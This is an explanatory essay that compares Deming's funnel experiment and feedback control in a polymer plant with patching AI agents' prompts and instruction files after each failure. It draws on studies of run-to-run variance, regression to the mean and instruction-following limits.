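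A chart of these estimates looks like a control chart, but people choose its limits to balance the cost of an adjustment against the cost of running off target. When adjustments are cheap, the limits should be narrow, even if the evidence of a shift is weak. The best limits widen near the end of a production run, because few pieces remain to benefit from a correction.

A dead band can also help when adjustment costs nothing. Del Castillo and Göb report a 1993 result by Jensen and Vardeman that if the operator can't set the machine exactly, the best policy is to ignore small deviations, since a small correction may add more error than it removes. Trietsch reaches a similar conclusion about Grubbs's rule when the operator bases each adjustment on a large sample and the adjustment itself carries a random error.

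Lowering the gain is another way to adjust less. Luceno and Box (1994), in *Discrete Proportional-Integral Control with Constrained Adjustment*, note that a minor increase in the variance of the output can allow a very large reduction in the adjustments. For example, for the drifting funnel with w² = 0.5s², lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the variance of the results by about 8% and reduces the average squared adjustment by about 61%.

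### Feedback in a polymer plant

Vander Wiel and colleagues tested the argument on a real product. General Electric made a polymer resin in five batch reactors and measured the viscosity of each finished batch. The target was 100 units, and a batch normally needed 50 gallons of catalyst, both on scales that disguise the real figures. Experienced operators had traditionally chosen the exact amount of catalyst by judgement. The plant later tried a control-chart scheme, in which they changed the amount by one gallon only when the chart signalled.

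The team fitted a model to data from about 450 batches made in May and June 1988, then refined it with later data. The model treats a batch's viscosity as the sum of the catalyst's effect, a disturbance that partly carries over to the next batch, and an independent error. Some carry-over was to be expected because the reactors never emptied completely. The disturbance wanders but tends to return to its average, unlike the drifting funnel, which moves in random steps. The team used the model to derive a rule for how much catalyst to use in the next batch. The amount is 50 gallons, plus 80% of the last batch's departure from 50 gallons, minus 0.4 times its departure from 100 units of viscosity. If the last batch used 52 gallons and came out at 103, the next one gets 50 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 50.4 gallons. Since the team took each gallon to add 1.5 units of viscosity, the rule corrects about 60% of the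 last miss and lets earlier corrections fade.

The table gives the typical miss for one reactor, measured as the square root of the average squared miss.

| | No adjustment (estimated) | Actual | New rule, no laboratory delay (estimated) | New rule, always one batch late (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, 106 batches | 6.00 | 4.15 | 2.96 | 3.66 |
| 1989, 213 batches | 8.62 | 3.48 | 3.37 | 6.59 |

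In 1988, when the operators still used their own judgement, the average squared miss was about half what it would have been with a fixed amount of catalyst. The new rule would have halved it again. By 1989 the rule was in use, and the actual miss was 60% smaller than the estimate for no adjustment.

Even Rule 2 would probably have helped here. Under Rule 2, each result equals the difference between two neighbouring results of the unadjusted process. If those results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the original variance. Rule 2 therefore gives a lower variance than a fixed setting whenever ρ is above 1/2. The team's first fitted model implies a correlation of about 0.8 between neighbouring batches, so Rule 2 would cut the variance by about 60%.

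Nobody ran the reactors with a fixed amount of catalyst for comparison, so the figures for no adjustment are calculations that depend on the value of 1.5 units per gallon. Vander Wiel and colleagues also report that after the plant installed the rule and a monitoring chart, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35% and almost no product was outside the specification. Staff credited much of this to the new system and its fit with other engineering work, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the rule. The case still answers Wynne's complaint that nobody has shown such adjustment to be practical, because the plant tried it on one reactor and the managers then asked for it on all of them.

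The team used a monitoring chart because feedback can hide a fault. Under the new rule, only about a quarter of a lasting shift in the process would show up in the viscosity. Macgregor himself had written in 1988 that people might think of automatic control strategies as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level". The team left out the standard refinement that would have removed the last quarter, because they wanted to find the causes of such shifts. Using the chart, the staff found a faulty valve that left catalyst in the feed line, and a limit on how fast the reactors could shed heat. They reprogrammed the temperature control, which made the viscosity more consistent, and the company began rebuilding the heat-exchange system, changes that Deming would have recognised as fundamental.

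### What feedback requires

A defender of Deming can accept all of this and still object to most everyday adjustment. Vander Wiel and colleagues agree with Deming that control can harm a process whose results are independent. They say control succeeds only when past data predict future results well and someone can adjust something that has a predictable effect. The operator, like anyone who hopes to use prompt patches as feedback, therefore needs a measured error, an adjustment with a known effect, and evidence of drift or a bad starting point.

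All the rules for setting the gain require an error with a size and a direction. An operator who sees a viscosity of 103 knows to use less catalyst and roughly how much less, but can't work out either from a note that the batch failed. The measurement must also arrive in time. In the 1989 data, waiting one more batch for the laboratory result would have nearly doubled the typical miss, from 3.37 to 6.59.

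The effect of an adjustment is easy to misjudge. The polymer plant had a rule of thumb that a gallon of catalyst added 0.75 units of viscosity, half of what the team settled on. An operator who trusted it and tried to correct each miss in full would adjust by twice the miss, which is a gain of 2 in the funnel's terms. On a stable process, that makes the results swing from one side of the target to the other with a variance that grows without limit. Triantafyllopoulos, Stillman and Harris point out that common feedback schemes assume an adjustment's effect is known and is complete before the next observation, and argue that modern manufacturing needs methods that relax both assumptions.

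An operator can look for drift by leaving the process alone for a while, or by subtracting the recorded adjustments from the results, and then comparing results that are close together with results that are far apart. If the process is stable, the average squared difference is 2s² however far apart the results are. If the process average takes random steps, the squared difference between results j drops apart averages 2s² + jw². With w² = 0.5s², it is 2.5s² for neighbours and 7s² for results ten drops apart, so the drift is easy to see in a long record. With w² = 0.05s², the two figures are 2.05s² and 2.5s², and an operator with only a few dozen results couldn't reliably tell them apart.

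## Where a prompt patch resembles moving the funnel and where it does not

In this comparison, a run of the AI agent is a drop, the prompt is the funnel's position, and a failure is a miss. The chance error is whatever makes two runs of the same task with the same prompt end differently. If the prompt, model, tools and mix of tasks stay the same, the agent is a stable process with a constant failure rate. A single failure then doesn't indicate that the process has changed, just as a red bead on a worker's paddle doesn't in Deming's red bead experiment.

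### Prompt changes that follow Deming's rules

A prompt patch is most like moving the funnel when a result can have too much or too little of something, such as length. Suppose a company wants its agent's replies to customers to be about 200 words long, and the prompt already produces that length on average. By chance, one reply is 60 words too long and the next will be 40 words too short. Suppose also that a developer can shift the average length by any exact number of words, which nobody can do in practice.

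Under Rule 2, the developer reads the 260-word reply and adds "be brief", which lowers the average to 140 words. The next reply is 100 words long, whereas the old prompt would have given 160. The developer then adds "be thorough", which raises the average to 240. In the long run, the variance of the reply length doubles, as it does with the funnel.

A developer follows Rule 3 by going back to the original template after each failure and writing a new correction for the latest one. After the 260-word reply, the correction brings the average reply down to 140 words, as under Rule 2. After the 100-word reply, the developer goes back to the template, which averages 200 words, and corrects it upward by 100, so replies now average 300. This correction is too large because the previous correction caused most of the shortfall. Going back to a template does not cause this problem if the developer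 adds the same thing every time, such as the 200-word target.

Rule 4 corresponds to rewriting the prompt from the agent's own last output. For example, the developer pastes the latest reply into the prompt as a model to copy, then replaces it with the next reply. The 260-word reply sets the new average at 260 words, the next reply is 220 words, and the average moves to 220. The instructions can also wander if a developer keeps asking the agent to restate them and saves each restatement as the new prompt.

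### How much results vary under the same prompt

These habits do harm only if chance plays a large part in the results. To measure the effect of chance, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software problems without changing anything between runs. They tested twelve combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools). Within each combination, the best and worst overall scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

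Results on individual tasks varied far more. The model DeepSWE-preview had, on average, a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times, so about 37% of tasks would give a mixture of passes and failures in five attempts. The figure for a stronger model, Devstral-2, was about 27%.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, does not eliminate variation between runs, though it may seem the nearest equivalent to lowering the funnel. At a temperature of 0, the runs should in theory be identical, but the overall score still varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points, because the hardware and software that run a model introduce small numerical differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, after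 which small differences grew into different solutions. With one scaffold, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Newer models also vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs per task by each of five agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. The first runs produced 150 failures, and in 50 of those cases the same agent passed the same task in a later run. A team that patched the prompt after every failure would therefore have written at least a third of its patches for tasks that the agent could already do sometimes. Passes were no more dependable, since 68 of the 180 tasks that passed on the first run failed at least once later.

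The other 100 failures happened again in every later run that counted, and some agents fail even more consistently. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a set of database tasks three times. It passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and varied on 7, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 each varied on 21 or 22. Most of Sonnet 4.5's failures therefore looked persistent, but three runs are too few to show that a failure is permanent, because an agent that fails a task 80% of the time will fail it three times in a row about half the time.

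The overall failure rate can stay steady while individual tasks vary, as in any stable process. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), two models' overall success rates had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.7 points across three full repeats of a tool-use benchmark. But two agents with the same failure rate can fail differently. One might fail every task 10% of the time, while another always fails the same tenth of its tasks and always passes the rest. To distinguish such agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate (2p − 1)² for each task with pass rate p, then average over the tasks. The agent with scattered failures scores 0.64, and the one with fixed failures scores 1. A patch written for one of the first agent's failures is a response to chance, whereas the second agent has particular faults that might be fixable.

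A recorded failure may also be a mistake by the grader. Many teams use a second language model to judge an agent's answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning such a judge on exactly the same answers changed 21.2% of its individual verdicts, although the overall score moved by only about a point. A developer who patches the prompt after a wrong verdict is moving the funnel in response to a measurement error.

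### Where the comparison breaks down

A correction to a prompt can overshoot if the failure has a direction. An agent whose replies were too long may start making them too short, and one that was too generous with refunds may become too strict. But many failures have no direction or size. When a coding agent edits the wrong file, there is no opposite mistake for a correction to cause, and a test that returns only pass or fail doesn't show how close the agent came to passing. Most agents therefore have no direct equivalent of Deming's doubled variance, and the quantity to watch is the failure rate.

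Moving the funnel 3 inches moves the average landing point 3 inches, but nobody knows a prompt patch's effect in advance, even when the direction is clear. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each, beginning the prompt with either "Please" or "I order you". The choice of opening changed the share of correct answers on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points. "Please" did better on some questions and "I order you" on others, and the differences cancelled out across the whole set. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-3.5, an older model, put a question in a different category after someone added a grammatical article to a category's definition.

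Every prompt patch may therefore introduce a random error of its own. An operator who can't set a machine exactly does best to ignore small deviations, and a developer has a similar reason to hesitate before patching a prompt to fix a small fault.

Moving the funnel also shifts every later drop by the same amount, whereas a change to an agent can help with one task and hurt another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a model before and after additional training on 507 business tasks. The average pass rate rose in all five areas of business, by 4 to 15 points. The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the 417 changes were large enough to distinguish from run-to-run noise, so many of the apparent declines may have been due to chance. Retraining alters the model itself,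 but a sentence in a prompt can also have side effects, because the model receives it at the start of every task.

The funnel has only one position at a time, so each move replaces the last. A patch usually stays in the prompt when someone adds the next one, so the prompt may end up containing both "be brief" and "be thorough".

The most important difference is that a patch can permanently remove a cause of failure. Suppose the agent promised an impossible refund because nobody had told it the company's refund policy. It will tend to repeat the mistake whenever a customer asks for a refund, and a sentence stating the policy may end the problem. Adding the missing policy changes the system, so it is closer to changing the beads in the bin than to moving the funnel, which cannot make the marble scatter less. If the prompt already stated the policy and the agent ignored it once in fifty emails,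 adding a second sentence to repeat it would be much more like reacting to chance.

Many causes of an agent's failures lie outside its prompt. In the car-software tests described in *ARIA* (2026), an agent ran each of six test scenarios five times, and three scenarios gave the same outcome every time. Most of the variation in the others came from runs that stopped with an error before the agent gave a verdict, for example because it reached its step limit. *Why 'Fix the Prompt' Is a Root Cause Fallacy*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, adds out-of-date documents and model updates that a provider makes without changing the model's name. The post concludes that the prompt is "almost never the root cause". That goes too far, since a developer can easily leave a refund policy out of the prompt, but the post is right that engineers blame the prompt partly because they can change it.

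A silent model update, or a change in the work itself, can also make the failure rate drift. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a harder task and 80% of the time on an easier one. If three-quarters of its work is the harder task, it succeeds 35% of the time overall. If the proportions reverse, its success rate rises to 65%, although neither the agent nor the prompt has changed. Some adjustment can be right when the rate drifts, but a developer has to notice the drift first, and one failed run is weak evidence of it.

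### An illustration with two kinds of prompt

Most failures have no size or direction, so a better model of patching than Rule 2 is one in which each failure leads to a new prompt of unknown quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team rewrites the prompt after every failure and leaves it alone after a success, and that each new version is equally likely to have a failure rate of 5% or 15%.

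A prompt that fails on 5% of runs lasts 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average before it fails, and one that fails on 15% lasts 1/0.15 = 6.7 runs. Since each rewrite is equally likely to produce either, the average time between failures is (20 + 6.7)/2 = 13.3 runs. The long-run failure rate is therefore 1/13.3, or 7.5%. This is lower than 10%, the average of the two rates, because the team keeps the better prompts longer and so spends three-quarters of its runs on them.

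The table shows the chance of failure on a given run for two teams with this habit.

| | Team that began with a 5% prompt | Team that began with a 15% prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Run 11 | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Run 21 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Run 51 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Rewriting the prompt after every failure raises one team's failure rate from 5% to 7.5% and lowers the other's from 15% to 7.5%.

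Neither team's agent has a steady failure rate. Half of the rewrites leave the rate unchanged, so the agent keeps alternating between an average of 40 runs at 5% and about 13 at 15%. Over 1,000 runs, the rate changes about 37 times. Rewriting the prompt after every failure leads to about 75 failures in those runs, with a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 50 and a standard deviation of 7 for a prompt that always failed 5% of the time.

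Rewriting a prompt only after it fails is a crude way of searching for a better one, because good prompts tend to last longer than bad ones. The funnel rules have no similar effect. Under Rule 2, the experimenter moves the funnel after every drop that isn't a perfect hit, so a good position is no more likely to last than a bad one. The weakness of the prompt search is that even a prompt with a 5% failure rate eventually fails, and the team then discards it. A team that could recognise such a prompt would stop rewriting when it found one, after two rewrites on average if it began with a 15% failure rate, but telling 5% from 15% takes many more runs than one.

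Rewriting the prompt after every failure helps a team only if its current prompt fails more often than the long-run rate the habit produces. That rate is the harmonic mean of the failure rates new prompts might have, or the reciprocal of the average number of runs between failures. If half of new prompts failed 0.5% of the time and the other half 15%, the long-run rate would be just under 1%, and even the team that began at 5% would gain. If the possible rates were 5% and 50%, the long-run rate would be about 9%, and the same team would end up with more failures.

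A developer aims each real patch at a particular failure and usually keeps most of the old text, so patches aren't random draws. A good diagnosis can make the next prompt better than the last, but side effects and conflicting instructions can make it worse. Nobody can tell from the arithmetic alone which effect is larger.

### Why patches seem to work

Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks and fails each of them 10% of the time. On the first run, about 100 tasks fail. The team adds a sentence to the prompt that has no effect, then reruns the 100 failed tasks. About 90 of them pass, so the patch seems to have fixed 90% of the failures. About 90 of the 900 tasks that passed the first time would fail if the team reran them, but a team checking a repair has little reason to do so. If it did, it might mistake the new failures for side effects of the patch and write another patch.

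A team that patches a prompt only after failures always compares the new prompt with a run that went badly, so almost any patch will appear to help because of regression to the mean. After an unusually bad result, the next one tends to be closer to average, since bad luck contributed to the first and usually doesn't repeat.

Sediqin and colleagues measured the effect without changing any prompt. They repeated 50 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark five times with each of five agents, scoring results from 0 to 1. Among tasks that moved between the pass, partial and fail ranges during the repeats, those that had originally failed rose by an average of 0.27 to 0.67, depending on the agent, while those that had originally passed fell by 0.12 to 0.31. Across all tasks, no agent's average score rose by more than 0.03. Some of the rise among failed tasks is unavoidable, since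 a failed task that changes range can only move up, and a team that reruns only its failures makes the same one-sided comparison.

A single successful rerun is weak evidence that a patch works if the task usually passes without it. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a pass if the patch works divided by the chance of a pass if it does nothing. If the task passes 90% of the time anyway, the ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because the first chance can't exceed 1. A developer who gave the patch a 50% chance of working should raise that estimate to only about 53% after seeing the pass.

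The same result is much stronger evidence on a task that seldom passes. If the old prompt passed 10% of the time, the ratio could be as high as 10, which would raise the 50% estimate to 91%. If the task could never pass under the old prompt, one pass would prove that something had changed. To interpret the rerun, the developer needs a no-change baseline, found by running the old prompt several more times and counting how often it passes.

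Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, included such a baseline in an experiment on bugs in real Python programs. They had GPT-5.4 mini attempt 75 repairs six times each and collected 181 failures. They then retried each failure from the original files in five ways. One retry used the same prompt unchanged, and the other four added information about the failed attempt, such as a record of it or a lesson the model had written about the likely cause and what to do next.

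With the lesson in the prompt, 67 of 180 retries succeeded, or about 37%. With the prompt unchanged, 54 of 181 succeeded, or 29.8%, which is about four-fifths of the rate with the lesson. A developer who hadn't run this baseline might have credited the lesson with all 67 successes. Success rates with the four kinds of added information were 5.5 to 9.9 points above the baseline, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, since the confidence intervals ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 19. It is also easier to write a lesson that helps once, on the bug it describes, than a standing instruction that must suit every later task.

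The failures differed from one another more than the prompts did. Seventeen of the 181 succeeded in all five retries, so any patch would have seemed to fix them, and 63 failed in all five. Ye and colleagues also reran each program's full set of tests on the successful repairs. Repairs made after the agent had seen the earlier test results broke something else more often, which reduced the apparent gain.

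Comparing average scores doesn't remove the problem if the team runs each version only once. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) contains an accidental placebo test of a system in which several AI agents work in turn to identify rare diseases. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The removed agents worked only after the diagnoses had been ranked, so they couldn't have affected the ranking. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first still changed by as much as 2.4 percentage points, because another agent produced new random results in each rerun. Taken at face value, the largest change would have meant that removing an agent that writes summaries improved the diagnoses. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), researchers ran 432 combinations of task and agent set-up five times each, and about 54% of the variance in scores was run-to-run noise.

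Regression to the mean doesn't show that a patch was useless, because a real improvement can happen at the same time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares older and newer versions of two language models, question by question. The newer versions mostly did better on questions the older versions usually got wrong and worse on those the older versions usually got right, as regression would predict. But one model got worse at physics and better at law, while the other did the opposite, and regression can't explain why scores in different subjects moved in different directions.

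## Adding a rule to the instructions after every mistake

Many software developers routinely patch prompts. Their coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, and when an agent makes a mistake, someone adds a line to the file. The file is usually called AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories, or project folders, that contain such a file. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), developers on GitHub use these files more than any other way of configuring a coding agent, and often use nothing else.

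### The case for a rule per mistake

In *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), Mitchell Hashimoto calls the practice harness engineering, after the harness of tools and instructions around a model. He writes that whenever an agent makes a mistake, the developer should engineer a solution "such that the agent never makes that mistake again". Every line in the instruction file for Ghostty, his terminal program, is there because of something an agent did badly, and he reports that the file "almost completely resolved" these problems. skzl-ai's *Field Notes* (2026) attributes the same habit to Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code: "Anytime we see Claude do something incorrectly we add it to the CLAUDE.md."

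An agent usually starts each session with no record of the last one, so a correction typed in one session is lost in the next. A line added to the instruction file carries over to every later session, including those of colleagues.

Many early mistakes also happen because nobody told the agent a fact it needed. Python projects install their packages with different tools, for example, and an agent that doesn't know a project uses uv may well pick another. One line in the instructions can correct this. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. A file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it, which may explain part of the gap. But the agents also used project-specific tools more often with a file than without one.

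Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar effect from a warning. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full set an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. The average run time was 2,689 seconds without the file and 2,066 seconds with it. The comparison covers only five tasks and isn't statistically significant, but the warning is a plausible cause, since an agent without it can find out how slow the tests are only by running them.

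Hashimoto gives no counts, and some of the behaviour he saw might have gone away without a new line. But his examples are of an agent that repeatedly ran the wrong commands, which suggests a persistent fault. In its documentation, Anthropic advises users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. mejba.me reports that Cherny's team also limits the file's growth by removing lines as models improve, and keeps about a hundred instructions.

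### Adding a sentence or building a check

Hashimoto recommends two remedies. For simple problems, such as a wrong command, he adds a sentence to the file. He also builds tools, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs selected tests, so that the agent can detect problems itself.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that relied increasingly on checks. Over five months, the company's Codex agents wrote about a million lines of code for a product, and the engineers wrote none. The team tried "one big AGENTS.md", but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date, so they settled on a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. When documentation fell short, the team turned the rule into code. They had Codex write linters, programs that search code for forbidden patterns, with error messages that explain how to repair each fault. An agent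 therefore receives the relevant instruction when it breaks a rule.

A rule in a prompt works only as often as the model follows it. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, an older model, followed a single instruction at a time. It followed a ban on commas every time and a ban on particular words 95% of the time, but it wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. A short program can count sentences correctly every time and send the text back when the number is wrong.

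A check can have side effects, just as a sentence added to the prompt can, and someone has to maintain it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer's case study of 118 failures by coding agents, describes an automatic guardrail that repeated a false alarm weeks later. It also lists failures caused by the fixes themselves. One came from a timer that the developer had added to synchronise files in the background, so that agents would not edit out-of-date copies.

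### Tests of instruction files on coding tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents finish their work. They used 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder tried each task once with the developers' file, once with a model-generated file, and once with no file.

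The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). They also raised the cost of a task by about 19%, averaged over the four agents. The generated files lowered the success rate by 2%, which could also be due to chance, and raised the cost by 23%. On 300 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, generated files made almost no difference to the success rate and raised the cost by 20%.

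Much of the extra cost came from agents following the files' instructions. With a file, they ran more tests and read and searched more of the project. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning text with the developers' files than with none.

These figures are weaker evidence about the rule-per-mistake practice than they seem. Eight of the 12 developers' files included an overview of the code, and the files didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. A task also counted as solved whenever the tests passed, so an agent could succeed even if it installed packages with the wrong tool or ignored the project's naming style. A file that prevented every such mistake might therefore score no better than an empty one, although its users would have good reason to keep it.

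Khatri repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on tasks from three projects. Sonnet 4.6 passed 55.6% of its runs with the full file in the prompt and 53.3% without it, while GPT-5.5 passed 56.9% and 58.8%. With at most 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, so it can't rule out a useful benefit.

Khatri examined the near-misses, runs that failed only a few tests, and found none caused by the lack of a fact that an instruction file could have supplied. In one, the agent knew which inputs it had to reject but connected the check wrongly. In another, it built a whole optimisation step but introduced a bug. The agents lacked skill, which a line in a file rarely provides. On two of these tasks, further runs with the projects' real instruction files did no better than runs without them.

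### More rules to follow at once

Lines added to an instruction file after a mistake tend to stay there. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, cite a finding from *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) that, across 1,867 repositories, such files more than doubled in size over their lives. Deletions became rarer as the files aged.

IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how well models follow long lists of instructions. It tested 20 models on responses that each had to include between 10 and 500 specified words. Liu and colleagues re-scored 5,993 of those responses. Depending on the model, compliance ranged from 92% to 100% with ten required words and from 7% to 69% with 500. *AGENTIF* (2025) found a similar decline as instructions written for agents grew longer or contained more constraints.

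Newer models show the same pattern. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that had to satisfy between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules, such as ending with an exact sentence, were always present, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays from three of the models that satisfied every rule. The last row gives the share that would be expected from Claude Sonnet 5 if it followed each rule independently and as reliably in a long list as in a list of ten.

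| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 if reliability per rule stayed constant | 94% | 88% | 77% | 60% |

Some fall is inevitable, because a longer list has more rules to break. But the actual fall is much steeper than the extra chances to fail would explain, even though Eliav's added rules were easier than the five fixed ones. Sonnet 5 must therefore have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew.

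Real tasks rarely require an essay to satisfy 80 rules at once, since most lines in a real instruction file don't apply to the task at hand. To account for this, Liu and colleagues collected 3,200 items from real instruction files and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrite 2,560 of them as rules about the wording of a reply that a program could check. Most of these rules applied to only one format, such as an email. The researchers then gave Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 writing tasks in six formats, with instruction files of different lengths.

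For the full collection, the models followed the largest number of relevant rules when the file held 200 items, with Haiku following 5.0 and Sonnet 23.8. With all 3,200 items loaded, those numbers fell to 0.6 and 4.0. The researchers also tracked the relevant rules from a 40-item file. Sonnet followed 91% of them in that file but only 5% when the other items were loaded too, while Haiku went from 27% to 5%.

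The decline that IFScale found in 2025 also appears in models released in 2026, but it is less clear that it matters at ordinary file sizes. The developers' files in Gloaguen and colleagues' sample averaged 641 words, roughly the length of 20 items in Liu and colleagues' collection, and their length had no significant effect on the results. Liu and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of real configuration files, by McMillan and by Zhang and colleagues, which found no drop in compliance over the small ranges of length they tested. A team that adds a line after every failure could eventually exceed those ranges, but a file of 20 lines is probably still too short for its length to reduce compliance.

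Liu and colleagues argue mathematically that there is a limit to how long a useful instruction file can be. Let w be the most value the agent can get from following any one instruction, Q the most instructions it follows per session on average, and c the smallest loss from loading one. A file of n instructions then adds at most wQ in value and loses at least nc, so the loss outweighs the value once n exceeds wQ/c. If w is 100 times c and the agent follows at most three instructions per session on average, no file of more than 300 instructions is worth having, however many mistakes the team has recorded.

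The argument depends on Q having a ceiling. Liu and colleagues also prove that if extra lines did not reduce compliance with the others, the best policy would be to add every line whose benefit, taken on its own, outweighs its drawbacks, as long as the file had room. Much of the disagreement about long files is therefore about how strongly lines interfere with each other at the lengths people use.

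### Rules that conflict, reach too far or go out of date

Instructions can interfere by contradicting each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, 2025) tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that conflict between them was an important reason compliance fell as instructions were added. They used models from 2025 or earlier, but even a better model can't follow two instructions that truly contradict each other.

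The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and 100 rules make 4,950. If one pair in a thousand conflicts, a file of ten rules will probably contain no conflict, while a file of 100 will contain about five. Someone adding a rule after a failure is thinking about that failure and may not reread the existing rules.

A rule can also be right for the case that prompted it and wrong elsewhere. Liu and colleagues give the example of "always use conda". Conda is another tool for managing Python packages, and the rule breaks the set-up of a project that uses uv. An instruction to run all the tests after every edit may be sensible for a change to a payment system but wasteful for a spelling correction. An agent that follows the instruction on every task will look diligent but cost more to run.

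One answer is to load a rule only when it applies. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system whose designers condensed 461 records of coding-agent failures into 15 guardrails. The system classifies each task and then loads the guardrails for that category. One version of Khatri's experiment with opshin tasks put the same text in a separate file for the agent to read on demand. Claude Code then started the full set of tests 1.67 times per run, compared with 2.44 when the text was always in its prompt. The comparison covers few tasks, so it shows only that reading on demand can work.

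Other rules stay in the instructions after they stop being useful, such as when the project changes its build tool or a new model no longer makes the old mistake. Lopopolo writes that a large manual becomes "a graveyard of stale rules" in which agents can't tell what is still true. His team runs an agent that searches the documents for outdated passages and proposes fixes. He reports this from experience and doesn't measure how much harm the old rules did.

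Developers have trouble finding stale lines because the mistake can be absent whether a rule is preventing it or is no longer needed. Liu and colleagues show that deleting the lines an agent ignores can remove a valuable rule that it often overlooks and keep a harmful one that it obeys. Anthropic's help page recommends a quarterly review to delete stale lines, but the reviewer has to guess which lines are stale unless someone runs the agent without each line to see whether the mistake returns.

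### Adding items or rewriting the file

A developer whose instruction file has grown too long might ask a model to shorten it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) warns against doing this after every update. In a case study on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a model rewrote all of its accumulated notes at each step. Once the notes had grown long, the model compressed them into a much shorter, vaguer summary, and performance dropped sharply. The paper calls this "context collapse". It also describes a "brevity bias", in which repeated optimisation tends to produce short, generic prompts that leave out the details an agent needs.

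The paper's method keeps the notes as separate items and changes them individually, so an edit to one item can't erase the others. That supports adding single lines over rewriting all the notes, but it doesn't show that developers should add a line after every failure. The case study also predates the models of 2026, which may summarise long notes better. The warning is consistent with Liu and colleagues' case for a short file, because a developer can delete an obsolete item without asking a model to rewrite the rest.

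### Which mistakes a new line can fix

Adding a rule after a mistake works best when the agent lacked a fact, such as a company's refund policy or a project's preference for uv. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear gain in success rates, but they similarly recommend that developers limit their files to requirements the agent wouldn't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

If an existing instruction was ambiguous, a developer should usually rewrite it instead of adding another. Suppose the file contains "run the tests" and the agent runs the full 20-minute test suite after every edit. Changing the line to "run the tests for the files you changed" removes the ambiguity without making the list longer. Adding a second line that begins "but don't run all the tests" would leave the agent with two instructions to reconcile. Anthropic advises users to keep instructions specific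 and concise because Claude then follows them more consistently.

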